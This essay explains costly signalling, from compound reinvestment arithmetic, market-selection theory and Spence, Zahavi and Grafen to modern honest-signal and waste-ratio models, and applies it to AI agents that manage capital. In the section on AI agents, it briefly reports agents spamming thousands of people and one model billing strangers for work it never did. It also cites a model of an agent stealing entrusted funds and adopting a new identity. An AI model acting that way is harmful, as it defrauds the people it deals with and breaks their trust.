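# Costly signalling and spending that improves competitive position

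## Why reinvestment is expected to win, and how spending could beat it

Costly signalling is spending, in money or effort, that persuades others of something about the spender that they cannot check themselves. Examples include a peacock's tail, a designer handbag, a television campaign with almost no information about the product, a dividend from a company that could use the cash, and a large public donation. Economists took up the subject in 1973, when Michael Spence argued that a degree can raise a graduate's pay by revealing ability even if it adds none. Biologists arrived at a similar account of animal display two years later.

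This kind of spending is hard to explain with theories of competition, because money spent on display is not invested in machines, stock or research. A rival that spends nothing on display should therefore grow faster and, given long enough, own nearly everything. For the spenders to keep up, being seen to spend has to raise their growth or their chance of survival enough to make up for the investment they forgo. The required increase can be calculated exactly, starting from compound interest.

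### Compounding at equal returns

Suppose two agents (people, firms or programs that control capital) each have wealth of 100 and earn 10% a year. The thrifty agent puts all of its returns back into productive capital, so its reinvestment rate, the share of returns it puts back, is 100%. The other agent spends 2% of its wealth at the end of each year. Its 100 grows to 110, it spends 2.20, and it starts the next year with 107.80. It has put back 7.80 of its 10 in returns, so its reinvestment rate is 78%.

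The thrifty agent owns 73% of their combined wealth after 50 years, 88% after 100 years, and 98% after 200 years. The spender's share shrinks even though its fortune multiplies more than 1,800 times in the first century.

The ratio of the two fortunes after t years is (1/0.98)^t. The 10% return cancels because both agents earn it, so growth in total wealth does not help the spender keep its share. Starting with less wealth only delays the result. If a thrifty agent starts with 1% of all wealth and spenders hold the rest, it owns half after about 228 years and 99% after about 228 more.

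Few fortunes grow for that long without interruption by wars, taxes or careless heirs. Trammell argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that such interruptions could disappear if people use AI to lock in a more stable world or to control the wealth they leave behind. Trammell expects that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for long-run returns. Only a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or philanthropy on an unprecedented scale, would prevent this.

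*If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to companies that AI agents run. It argues that because agents can copy themselves, such a company doesn't get sloppy as it grows, and that one that reinvests all its excess capital expands until it owns everything worth owning. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise about size. If returns fall as an agent grows, the two agents no longer earn the same 10%, and the arithmetic above stops applying. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the related possibility that some humans or AIs value accumulation for its own sake. Such an owner would have no reason to spend on anything that didn't speed up growth.

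### When prices respond

In a real market, an investor's purchases move prices, so a large investor can reduce its own returns by bidding up prices. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out who wins in that case. In their model, traders meet repeatedly in an economy with one consumption good. For each state that could occur next period, they can buy an Arrow security, an asset that pays out only in that state. Each trader has a savings rule, which sets the fraction of wealth to invest, and a portfolio rule, which divides the investment among the assets.

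Blume and Easley (2007) restated the result in *Market Competition and Selection*. If one trader's rules give a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's, that trader eventually controls all the wealth, and prices settle where they would if that trader were alone in the market. A trader maximises this growth rate by saving at the highest rate and dividing the savings among the assets in proportion to the true probabilities. Nobody has to intend this or be especially good at it. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

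The traders in the 1992 model follow fixed rules. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, extended the analysis to traders who choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then showed that when markets are complete, so that traders can insure against every contingency, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and their discount factors, the weight each trader puts on the next period relative to this one.

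Greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs, and vice versa, by an amount that can be calculated. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives each trader a survival index equal to the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. For traders with logarithmic utility, the discount factor is also the fraction of wealth they save. A trader who saves 99% of wealth each period but believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has almost the same index as one who saves 97% and knows the coin is fair, so two percentage points of extra saving offset a fairly large error.

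*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists cases where markets can fail to favour correct beliefs, including incomplete markets and consumption that grows too quickly. Some of these failures don't weaken the case for saving. In one incomplete-market example, over-optimistic traders bid asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly consume more now and save less, and disappear as a result. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay did construct a counterexample, though, in which a market with only money and one risky asset drives out a trader with correct beliefs and little impatience.

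For visible expenditure, the more important assumption is that every trader in the basic model faces the same prices. Nobody refuses to deal with a trader, charges one borrower more than another, or doubts that the other side will pay. Spending therefore cannot buy better terms and can only be a loss. This result follows from how the model is set up, so an argument for spending has to begin by questioning that setup.

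### The break-even condition

Suppose, then, that spending can change an agent's return. Let c be the share of wealth that the agent spends each period, r its return without the spending, and r′ its return with it. Each period the spender's wealth grows by a factor of (1 − c)(1 + r′), and without the spending it would grow by 1 + r. The spender grows faster only if

(1 − c)(1 + r′) > 1 + r, which is the same as r′ > (r + c)/(1 − c).

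With r at 10% and c at 2%, r′ must exceed 12.24%. A return of 12% is not enough because 100 grows to 112, the agent spends 2% of that, and 109.76 remains, while the thrifty agent has 110. The required return rises quickly with the share spent. An agent that spends 10% of its wealth each year needs more than 22.2%, and one that spends 20% needs more than 37.5%.

This assumes that the agent has to repeat the spending every period to keep the benefit. Recognition would cost much less if it lasted. If a single outlay of 2% raised returns for ten years, the agent would break even with a return of just over 10.22% a year over that time.

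Spending can also speed up growth by making returns steadier, even if it doesn't raise the average return. An agent whose returns alternate between a gain of 40% and a loss of 20% averages 10% a year but compounds at only 5.8%, since 1.40 × 0.80 is 1.12 over two years. If spending 2% of its wealth each year gave that agent a steady 10% return, perhaps because a lender would now support it through bad years, its wealth would grow at 7.8% a year instead.

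Across a large population of similar agents, the share that survives each period also multiplies the growth factor. If 5% of agents fail each year and returns stay at 10%, an outlay of 2% pays for itself only if it cuts the failure rate below about 3.1%. If fewer than 2% fail without the spending, even eliminating failure would not recover the outlay. Spending can also make failure more likely by draining reserves. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, and that a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually.

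### Four things that can happen to the money

The condition assumes that the money spent is lost, but whether it is depends on where it went. Discussions of signalling often conflate four cases with quite different costs. Suppose again that an agent with wealth of 100 and a normal return of 10% spends 2.

The spender's hurdle is the 12.24% worked out above whether it burns the 2 or gives it away. Burning destroys the 2, but society loses nothing from a gift because somebody else can invest the money. The giver's relative position depends on who receives the gift. If a rival of equal size received it, the giver would need 14.49% that year to stay level, since it would start with 98 and the rival with 102.

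A bond, such as a tenant's deposit, is money or an asset that the owner forfeits for misbehaving and otherwise keeps. The well-behaved agent gets its 2 back and loses only what the money would have earned in the meantime. Even if the deposit pays no interest, the agent needs a return of only 10.20% on the other 98 to break even. If it uses the 2 to buy a machine, the purchase counts as reinvestment, not spending, because the machine is productive capital and has to earn the usual 10%.

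Many real expenses combine practical and visible spending. A solid headquarters keeps the rain out and also impresses bankers. Visible expenditure is the part that benefits the spender only if others see it, so its size is how much less the owner would spend if nobody else could see the building.

### Hidden quality and how spending reveals it

Why would anyone offer better terms to an agent for spending money? The usual answer is that the spending carries information.

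Two roofers quote for the same house. Only one does careful work, but their roofs look alike from the street, so the homeowner can't tell which one it is. Economists call this hidden quality the roofer's type. The careful roofer offers ten years of free repairs. This offer is a signal, an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see directly. The roofer is the sender and the homeowner is the receiver.

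Suppose a homeowner will pay £1,000 more for a roof believed to be sound, and roofers can signal soundness by offering a ten-year repair guarantee. A careful roofer expects to spend £200 on repairs over that period, so offering the guarantee gains him £800. A careless roofer expects to spend £3,000, so he would lose £2,000 by offering it. Only the careful roofer offers the guarantee, so the homeowner can tell them apart, which is called a separating outcome. If the guarantee lasted only a month, too short for most leaks to show, it would cost either roofer almost nothing. Both would offer it and the homeowner would learn nothing, which is called a pooling outcome.

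The guarantee is convincing without destroying anything, which is in tension with the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, the claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful.

Being recognised as reliable can help an agent grow faster by lowering the interest it pays on loans. For example, an agent with 100 borrows another 100 and earns 10% on the total. A lender who cannot tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones charges them all 9%, so the agent ends with 111. If the lender recognised the agent as reliable and charged 6%, it would end with 114. If getting that recognition costs the agent 2% of its wealth, it has 98 left, borrows another 98, and ends with 111.72. This is still more than 111, although the cost of signalling has used up about three quarters of the gain from the lower rate. If recognition lowered the rate only to 8%, the agent would end with 109.76, which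 is less than it would have had without signalling.

### Why AI agents raise the question

AI agents have begun to handle capital in ways that involve lenders, partners and authorities. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the payments company Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how the research company Andon Labs signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, then gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. Agents may also gain wider permission to operate, as Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (2026) reports a US state's proposal to let AI set up and run an entire business with a single human involved.

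PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents don't need wealth of their own, only permission to draw on someone else's funds. The credit record and reputation would then belong mostly to the company behind the agent, as would the decision to spend on either.

Counterparties have reason to want to know what kind of agent they are dealing with, whoever holds the money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the agents earned no revenue and sent 2,797 spam emails. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. A trustworthy agent that approaches a supplier looks much like Qwen 3.8 from the outside.

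A good record would help an agent, but it disciplines the agent only if the agent cannot easily abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation becomes better and longer established. At any point the agent can keep working honestly, or it can take a share of the funds entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start again, possibly under a new name. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to take. If the agent can easily get a new identity and quickly rebuild a credible record, reputation alone may not keep it honest. The paper therefore adds a bond that the agent forfeits for misconduct. A larger bond weakens the temptation but may make honest work more expensive.

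So far, tests in which agents spend real money have mostly shown the cost of spending. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. When no agent earns anything, the one that spends least wins, as the baseline predicts. But 77 hours was too short for any of these businesses to become known to a lender or a repeat customer, so the test does not measure r′.

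## When a costly signal is believed

Spending can get an agent better terms only if the people or programs it deals with draw the right conclusion from it. Biologists and economists have argued for fifty years about what makes such a signal believable, and especially about whether the sender has to waste anything. In biology, the dispute began over the peacock's tail.

### The tail as a test

Charles Darwin argued that a trait which shortens a male's life can still spread if females prefer males that have it, but he did not explain the preference. Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that the preference could reinforce itself, since a female that picks an attractive male tends to have attractive sons. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed instead that a male bird's showy tail is useful to the female because it endangers the male. Long, bright plumes attract predators and make escape harder,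 so a male that survives with them has shown that he can cope with those dangers.

Suppose that equal numbers of vigorous and weak males grow plumes, and that the plumes kill 20% of the vigorous males and 60% of the weak ones. Two thirds of the surviving plumed males are then vigorous, so a female that accepts only plumed males is more likely to get a vigorous mate. Zahavi conceded that she would do even better with an equally vigorous male that had no plumes, but she cannot identify him.

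Zahavi offered this as one possible explanation and said that his examples did not prove it. But Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle* that he later extended the handicap principle to every kind of signal and argued that signals evolve by a special process that favours waste over efficiency.

Most theorists were unconvinced by Zahavi's idea at first. John Maynard Smith pointed out that the sons of a choosy female inherit the dangerous tail along with the vigour, and it was not obvious that they would benefit overall. Davis and O'Donald modelled the idea and found that any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Maynard Smith tried a version in which daughters inherited the vigour without the tail, but it also failed. Richard Dawkins objected that if a burden is attractive because it is a burden, evolution should produce males with one leg and one eye.

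In these early models, a male either had the tail or did not, regardless of his condition. Weak males grew it as readily as strong ones and died as a result. The idea works much better if each male can adjust his display to his condition, and economists already had a model of that kind.

### Why only some senders can afford the signal

In Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y.

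Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't enrol, because they would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more. More productive workers do enrol, because they would spend only 0.75. Employers then find that their educated workers produce 2, so they have no reason to change the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort workers equally well.

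The model depends on single crossing, the condition that an additional unit of signal always costs a better type less than a worse one. The name comes from a graph with the amount of signal on one axis and pay on the other. Each type has a line through the combinations that it finds equally attractive. The worse type's line is steeper, because it needs more pay to make up for each extra unit of signal, so the two lines can cross only once. Some combination of signal and pay will therefore attract the better type and put off the worse one.

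In a simple example, being judged good is worth 100 to a sender of either type, and each unit of signal costs a good type 1 and a bad type 2. If receivers ask for 30 units, the bad type pays 60 to gain 100, so it imitates the good type and the signal reveals nothing. If they ask for 50 units, imitation would cost the bad type as much as it gains, so it stops. The good type pays 50 for the signal and still comes out 50 ahead.

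A very expensive signal can fail to convince anyone if it costs both types the same. If each unit cost both types 1, the bad type would imitate the good type up to 100 units, at which point neither type would gain anything from signalling.

### Grafen's model

*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave Zahavi's idea a mathematical form similar to Spence's, and most biologists then accepted it. In the model, females cannot see a male's true quality q, so they infer a perceived quality p from his level of advertising a. The male's fitness depends on all three. Natural selection shapes both how much a male of a given quality advertises and how females interpret the advertising, so neither sex has to calculate anything. The system is at equilibrium when no male would do better by advertising differently and no female would do better by interpreting the advertising differently.

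Grafen assumed that advertising lowers a male's fitness and that being judged higher in quality raises it. His third assumption, a biological form of single crossing, was that better males lose less fitness by advertising a little more, relative to the fitness they gain from a slightly better assessment. He proved that under these conditions an honest equilibrium exists, in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly.

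Grafen then argued in the other direction, starting from a stable system in which better males advertise more and gain from being judged better. Females would ignore a display unrelated to quality, so the display must be informative. But then any male could improve his standing by advertising slightly more. Since he doesn't, the extra advertising must cost him at least as much as he would gain from it. Better males advertise more, so the extra must cost them less. Grafen concluded that every signal of quality in such a system is a handicap, and that Zahavi had been right.

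His worked example shows how much advertising can reduce survival. A male of quality q who advertises at level a, where a is at least 1, survives with probability q raised to the power a. His mating success is p, the females' estimate of his quality, raised to a power that reflects how choosy they are. If that power is 3 and the weakest male has a q of 0.2, a male with a q of 0.8 advertises at a level of about 6.9, which cuts his chance of survival from 80% to 21%. The weakest male advertises at the minimum level and has a 20% chance of survival, while a middling male, with a q of 0.45, has a chance of about 8%.

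Display takes away most of the best males' chance of survival in this population, yet the most extravagant males still live about as long as the plainest ones. Someone who compared displays with survival might therefore decide that display is harmless. Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. If firms with grand headquarters grow as fast as their rivals, the headquarters may be cheap, or the firms may have been strong enough to grow faster without them.

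### Honesty without waste

Both Zahavi and Grafen held that an honest signal has to cost the honest sender something. The two-type example shows that it doesn't. Keep the value of being judged good at 100, and vary what it costs each type to send a single fixed signal. (A sender with nothing to gain is assumed to stay silent.)

| Cost to the good type | Cost to the bad type | Who sends it | What the good type keeps |
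|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Good type only | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | Good type only | 100 |
| −10 (it earns 10 by signalling) | 100 | Good type only | 110 |
| 60 | 60 | Both, if receivers believe it | Receivers stop believing it |

The bad type stays out in the first three cases because cheating would cost it 100, regardless of what the good type pays. In the last case, the signal is worthless even though the good type pays more than in any other case.

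Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved this for signals of any strength. They began with an extreme case in which a sender can claim any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it claims more. All senders are then honest and incur no cost. They also showed that there are smooth cost curves under which all senders are honest and incur almost no cost.

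Keeping a signal honest requires a high enough cost for exaggerating further, but the total cost of the signal can vary. If each point of perceived quality is worth 1, a sender whose true quality is 80 will stop at a claim of 80 only if one more point would cost at least 1. If the cost per point rises evenly from zero at the bottom of the scale to 1 at 80, an honest claim costs 40, half of the 80 that recognition is worth. If claims are free up to 79 and the cost per point rises evenly to 1 between 79 and 80, an honest claim costs only 0.5. If the cost per point kept rising at that rate, a claim of 90 would cost an additional 60 and bring in only 10 more.

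Whether such a steep curve is available depends on where the cost comes from. Lachmann and colleagues compared the peacock with the sparrow, whose black bib indicates how well it fights. The bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack weak birds with large bibs, which they can identify because a fight soon reveals a bird's strength. A peahen choosing a mate for his genes can't test them this way, because their quality shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expected signals to be low-cost where receivers can check a claim or share the sender's interests, and costly elsewhere.

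One weakness of these easily produced signals is that receivers punish a sender for what they think it claimed. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too, and harsher penalties make each mistake worse.

Signals can also be honest because signallers differ in what they stand to gain. Begging attracts predators, which are equally dangerous to hungry and full chicks, but a hungry chick gains more from the food, so it is worth its while to beg for longer. Honest begging remains costly in this case because the danger is no lower for the chick that needs the food. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, point out that this prediction holds only if the cost of begging is unrelated to the chick's condition. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that in a standard model of begging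 among relatives, even cost-free signals can be honest, and that they left all participants better off than costly ones did.

### When costs multiply

Getty (2006) objected to the handicap analogy in *Sexually selected signals are not similar to sports handicaps*. Spence's model subtracts the cost of education from the wage, with both measured in the same units. An animal's reproductive success, however, is its chance of surviving multiplied by its success in mating, and Getty argued that the solutions then look nothing like sports handicaps.

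A display can distinguish strong males from weak ones even if it lowers the strong male's chance of survival by more percentage points, because a male's expected number of mates is his chance of survival multiplied by the number of mates he gets if he survives. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) illustrates the usual requirement with an example of Getty's: growing a 101st eye spot should reduce a high-quality peacock's chance of survival by less than a low-quality one's. Suppose instead that a strong male has an 80% chance of surviving and a weak one 40%, and that a display raises a survivor's number of mates from two to three but cuts the strong male's chance of survival to 55% and the weak male's to 20%. The strong male loses 25 percentage points and the weak male 20, yet the strong male's expected number of mates rises from 1.6 to 1.65, while the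 weak male's falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Only the strong male benefits from the display, because he loses less than a third of his chance of survival while the weak male loses half.

Grafen's ratio condition allows for this, but the slogan that better types pay less leaves it out. The same applies to capital, because wealth also grows multiplicatively. A fee of 2 takes 2% from an agent with 100 and 20% from an agent with 10, so it can separate rich agents from poor ones even though both pay the same amount. It would not help a lender tell an honest agent from a dishonest one if both were equally rich and had as much to gain from the loan.

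Getty described display as an investment that better animals convert into offspring more efficiently, and urged biologists to study it as they study any other compromise between survival and reproduction. Penn and Számadó used this idea to argue against the whole handicap tradition. In their view, Grafen misread his own model. Each male in it displays up to the point where the harm from displaying more would outweigh the benefit, which is efficient rather than wasteful. The model shows that honest signals can be costly. Grafen inferred from this that they are honest because they are costly, but that does not follow. Penn and Számadó argue that the model instead supports Zahavi's different proposal of 1977, that males adjust their displays to their condition.

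They also complain that biologists use "handicap" to mean any trait that lowers survival, a signal that costs more than it needs to, or a signal that is honest because it is costly. Evidence that a trait lowers survival has often passed as evidence that its cost makes it an honest signal.

### The general solution of 2023

The examples so far show that some honest signals have no cost. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) set out to find every pattern of costs that keeps a signal honest. In their model, a sender's signal amounts to a request for a quantity z of some resource, such as food. If the receiver knew the sender's true quality, it would choose to give a quantity ẑ. The sender would usually like more than ẑ, so their interests conflict.

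Let B be the value of the resource to the sender. The question is what else the signal must do to the sender's payoff so that asking for exactly ẑ becomes its best choice. Számadó and colleagues call this additional effect the trade-off function, T. They worked it out with a Taylor series, which describes a curve near a point by its height, slope and curvature there. When costs and benefits add, the result is

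T = D − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of B at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the sender's gain from asking for slightly more. The third makes sure that ẑ is a peak and not a trough. D is the effect of the signal on the payoff of a sender that asks honestly, and it can differ from one quality to another. Adding B and T together, and leaving out the higher terms, gives a total payoff of

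B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)².

D raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. With ε equal to 1, a sender that asks for 3 units too many ends up 9 worse off than one that asks honestly, whether D is −20, 0 or +20. An honest signal can therefore be costly, free or profitable in itself. When survival and mating success multiply, D also appears in the other terms and the parts are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or profitable.

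Grafen's result was different because he and others had added the assumptions that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality sender incurs no cost. Together, these guarantee that every higher-quality sender incurs a cost.

The 2023 result has limits, some of which Számadó and colleagues state. It identifies the cost patterns that would support honesty, but not which patterns animals or firms actually face. It assumes an honest equilibrium, so it cannot be used to determine whether a population would reach one. It also describes payoffs only near the honest signal, so it does not rule out a cost large enough to make good types stop signalling, as a cost of 120 would in the two-type example.

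### Tests with people and animals

Számadó and co-workers also tested the idea on human players in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). Számadó, Zachar and Penn describe the design in *A general signalling theory* (2026). The experimenters paired senders with receivers at random and assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender could give a strong or a weak signal, and the receiver then handed over a resource or refused. High-quality senders paid for the strong signal in some treatments, got it free in others, and earned money by using it in the rest. Separately, the experimenters varied whether switching to the strong signal hurt nobody, hurt both types equally, or hurt low-quality senders more.

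Players were honest whenever the strong signal hurt low-quality senders more than high-quality ones, even if high-quality senders made money from it. They were not honest when the signal was expensive but hurt both types equally. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, the results cannot show how often such incentives arise outside the laboratory.

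Evidence from animals is harder to interpret. Számadó and colleagues cite findings that the peacock's train does not hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in Grafen's example, stronger males may have longer trains and also fly better in spite of them. The 2026 paper also cites Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment, which altered the tail lengths of male widowbirds, as proof that long tails are a good investment. But Zahavi also expected long tails to win mates, so a mating advantage does not show which theory is right.

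Paper wasps are a clearer example. Broken spots on a wasp's face indicate fighting ability and probably take very few resources to produce, but others of its species attack a weak wasp more if it has a strong wasp's markings.

### What the two sides still dispute

In *Honest signalling made simple* (2023), Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues responded to the critics, worried that people outside the field would conclude that costly signals cannot be honest. They reject the handicap principle, that all honest signals must be costly, but defend the handicap hypothesis, that some signals are honest because they cost worse types more, with honest senders also bearing a real cost. In their account, free and ruinous signals work in the same way. Honest senders bear little cost if it rises sharply where exaggeration begins, and a high cost if it rises gradually.

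The requirements for honest signalling reduce to a short argument. Each sender settles on the signal that gives it the largest benefit after costs. At that point, if the cost and benefit curves are smooth, a slightly stronger signal would add as much cost as benefit. If senders of different quality settle on different signals, receivers can tell them apart.

This is more general than Getty's idea that better senders must be more efficient. Chisausky and colleagues model a hungry chick that finds begging more tiring than a full one does, but gains more from being fed. In their model, the hungry chick begs at a level of about 5.7 and the full one at about 2.6. The hungry chick gets only 1.1 units of benefit per unit of cost, against 3.8 for the full one, so it is much less efficient by this measure. The signal is still honest, because raising the level of begging above 2.6 adds more benefit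 than cost for the hungry chick but not for the full one.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) reject the term "handicap". They also propose dropping the label "costly signalling", because a signal's cost means little unless it is compared with the signal's benefit. They offer instead a signalling trade-off theory, in which signals are honest when senders of different condition face different trade-offs. The theory is meant to cover social punishment and signals that seem physically impossible to fake, such as the deep roar of a large stag. It also covers deception. For example, an animal near death has little future to protect, so it may put more into display than its condition would normally justify.

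A theory this broad rules out rather little by itself, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. For decades researchers measured how much energy honest animals use on their signals, when they needed to know what a lower-quality animal would gain and lose by copying those signals.

The two sides largely agree on the substance. Both accept that an honest signal may cost its sender a lot, a little or nothing, that senders stay honest because they would lose by exaggerating, and that Zahavi's general principle is false. They still disagree about whether "handicap" is a useful name for the cases where honest signals cost a lot, and neither side knows how common those cases are in nature.

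A signal can also be only partly honest. Suppose being believed is worth 100, and sending the signal costs the good type nothing and the bad type 60. If receivers always believed the signal, every bad type would send it. One possible outcome is that receivers believe it 60% of the time, so a bad type breaks even on average by cheating, and some bad types cheat while others don't. The good type then gets 60 on average instead of 100.

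### What selection favours

If two good senders are equally well recognised, the one that spends less on its signal has more left to reinvest. In the two-type example, the good type has 100 left after sending the free signal and 50 after sending the expensive one. Receivers lose nothing by accepting the free signal, as long as bad types still find it too expensive to copy. Selection therefore favours efficient signallers, and it favours waste only where no available signal is cheap for good types and expensive for bad ones.

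A costly signal may be needed when the truth comes out late and nobody can penalise a liar afterwards. A wholesaler that tests each delivery before paying doesn't need one from its suppliers. A lender offering a ten-year loan to a newcomer is more like a peahen judging a peacock by his tail, especially if the borrower could vanish.

Wasteful signals may also survive out of habit. Grafen noted that his theory does not determine how receivers will interpret a signal that nobody currently sends. If lenders have learned to trust borrowers with expensive offices, the first honest borrower to offer cheaper proof may find that lenders don't understand it, while giving up the office makes the borrower look unreliable. Selection then favours whoever can provide the expected display at the lowest cost, even if everyone would be better off with another signal.

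Lachmann and colleagues observe that when a signal is costly to produce, selection keeps favouring senders who can produce it at lower cost, which may eventually destroy its value as evidence. A penalty that receivers impose is more durable because senders have no control over it. An AI agent seeking credit would therefore have most reason to spend conspicuously where lenders could neither check its record nor penalise it for defaulting.

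## How much of the gain is spent, and whether selection favours the spenders

An honest signal can take almost nothing from its sender, like the sparrow's bib, or most of its chance of survival, like the displays of the best males in Grafen's example. An agent that hopes to outgrow its rivals by spending visibly needs to know where it will fall between these extremes. The waste ratio measures this as the share of the gain from being correctly recognised that the sender spends on the signal. If recognition is worth 100 and the sender spends 30 on the signal, the waste ratio is 30%.

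For half a century after Spence, economists rarely studied what share of the gain is spent on signalling. Frankel and Kartik derived a short formula for it in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026).

### The formula

In their model, a sender's quality θ can be any number from zero upwards. A sender perceived as having quality θ receives a reward of sθ^β, where s is the stakes and β determines how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality. Doubling perceived quality doubles the reward if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2.

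The cost of a signal to a sender of quality θ is D/θ^σ, where D is the signal's difficulty, which is the same for everyone. The exponent σ measures the strength of single crossing, or how quickly the cost advantage of better senders grows with quality. If σ is 1, the same signal costs a sender twice as good half as much, and if σ is 2, it costs a quarter as much.

Now take a sender of quality t that could pass for a slightly better one by signalling slightly more. Its reward would rise at a rate of sβt^(β−1) per unit of quality claimed. In equilibrium the extra signal costs it exactly that much, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Since it pays only 1/t^σ of any difficulty, the difficulty has to rise at t by

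sβt^(β−1) × t^σ = sβt^(β+σ−1).

The worst type sends no signal, because receivers could not think any less of it. Adding up the increases from zero to θ gives the total difficulty of the signal that a sender of quality θ chooses:

D(θ) = sβθ^(β+σ)/(β+σ).

That sender pays D(θ)/θ^σ, which is sθ^β × β/(β+σ). Its reward is sθ^β, so the share it spends is

W = β/(β+σ).

In the textbook case, β and σ are both 1 and senders spend exactly half of what they gain. Take a sender of quality 80 whose reward is also 80. The part of its signal that sets it apart from senders of quality 40 must cost those senders 1 per point of quality, or they would send it too, but it costs the better sender only 0.5 per point. The better sender's cost per point rises steadily from almost nothing at the bottom of the scale to 1 at 80, so it spends 40 in total. If σ were 2, the part at 40 would cost it only 0.25 per point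 and the whole signal about 27, a third of the gain.

This is consistent with the finding of Számadó and colleagues that an honest signal can be free or even profitable, because Frankel and Kartik make the same two assumptions about cost as Grafen, and those assumptions rule out free signals. Nearly free signals remain possible. For example, the steep cost curve in the previous section, under which an honest claim of 80 cost only 0.5, has the same waste ratio as a σ of 159.

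The formula is exact only if the ratio of β to σ is the same across types. If β and σ vary within known limits, the waste also stays within known limits. For example, when rewards rise with the square of perceived quality and σ is between 1 and 3, senders spend between 40% and 67% of the gain.

### Why stakes and difficulty drop out

Neither s nor the difficulty of the signal appears in the formula. Doubling the stakes doubles the reward for being judged good, for imitators as well, so the signal must cost twice as much to keep them out and the share stays the same. A borrower seeking £1 million wastes the same proportion of the benefit as one seeking £1,000.

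More surprisingly, the difficulty of a signal does not affect how much effort people put into it. Suppose students reveal their ability through an exam, and the examiners double the effort each mark requires. Students aim for lower marks, and employers learn to read a lower mark as a sign of the same ability. Students end up making the same effort as before, because that effort is what keeps weaker students from imitating stronger ones.

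Frankel and Kartik apply this to American college admissions, where some reformers want shorter tests to reduce stress and others want harder tests to restore selectivity. Neither change would necessarily reduce the waste if it affected all students equally. A test that increased able students' relative advantage would reduce the waste, because it would raise σ.

The proportion of bad senders doesn't affect how much good senders spend on signalling either, as long as some senders are bad. Good senders spend as much when one sender in a million is bad as when half are, because receivers would still assume that a sender who didn't signal was one of the worst.

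These results hold only if better types have the same relative advantage with small signals as with large ones. In one of Frankel and Kartik's counterexamples, very large signals cost all types nearly the same. As the stakes rise, senders move towards those signals, and the waste ratio climbs from a half towards one. In another, better types have a larger relative advantage with large signals, and the waste ratio falls from a half towards a third as the stakes rise.

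### Many contestants, one prize

Competition can make rewards very steep. Suppose that N agents compete for a single contract, which goes to whichever appears best, and that their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent of quality θ wins only if the other N − 1 are all worse, which has a probability of θ^(N−1). So β is N − 1, and if σ is 1 the waste ratio is

W = (N − 1)/N.

Each contestant spends half of its expected gain when there are two, 90% when there are ten and 99% when there are a hundred. If ten compete for a contract worth 100, a contestant of quality 0.9 has a 39% chance of winning. It spends about 35 on its signal whether it wins or not, and keeps about 4 on average. Together, the ten spend an average of 90.

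Contestants waste a smaller share of the gain when there are more prizes or σ is larger. With a σ of 9, ten contestants would waste only half. But if the number of prizes stays fixed while similar contestants keep joining, the share approaches 100% for any σ.

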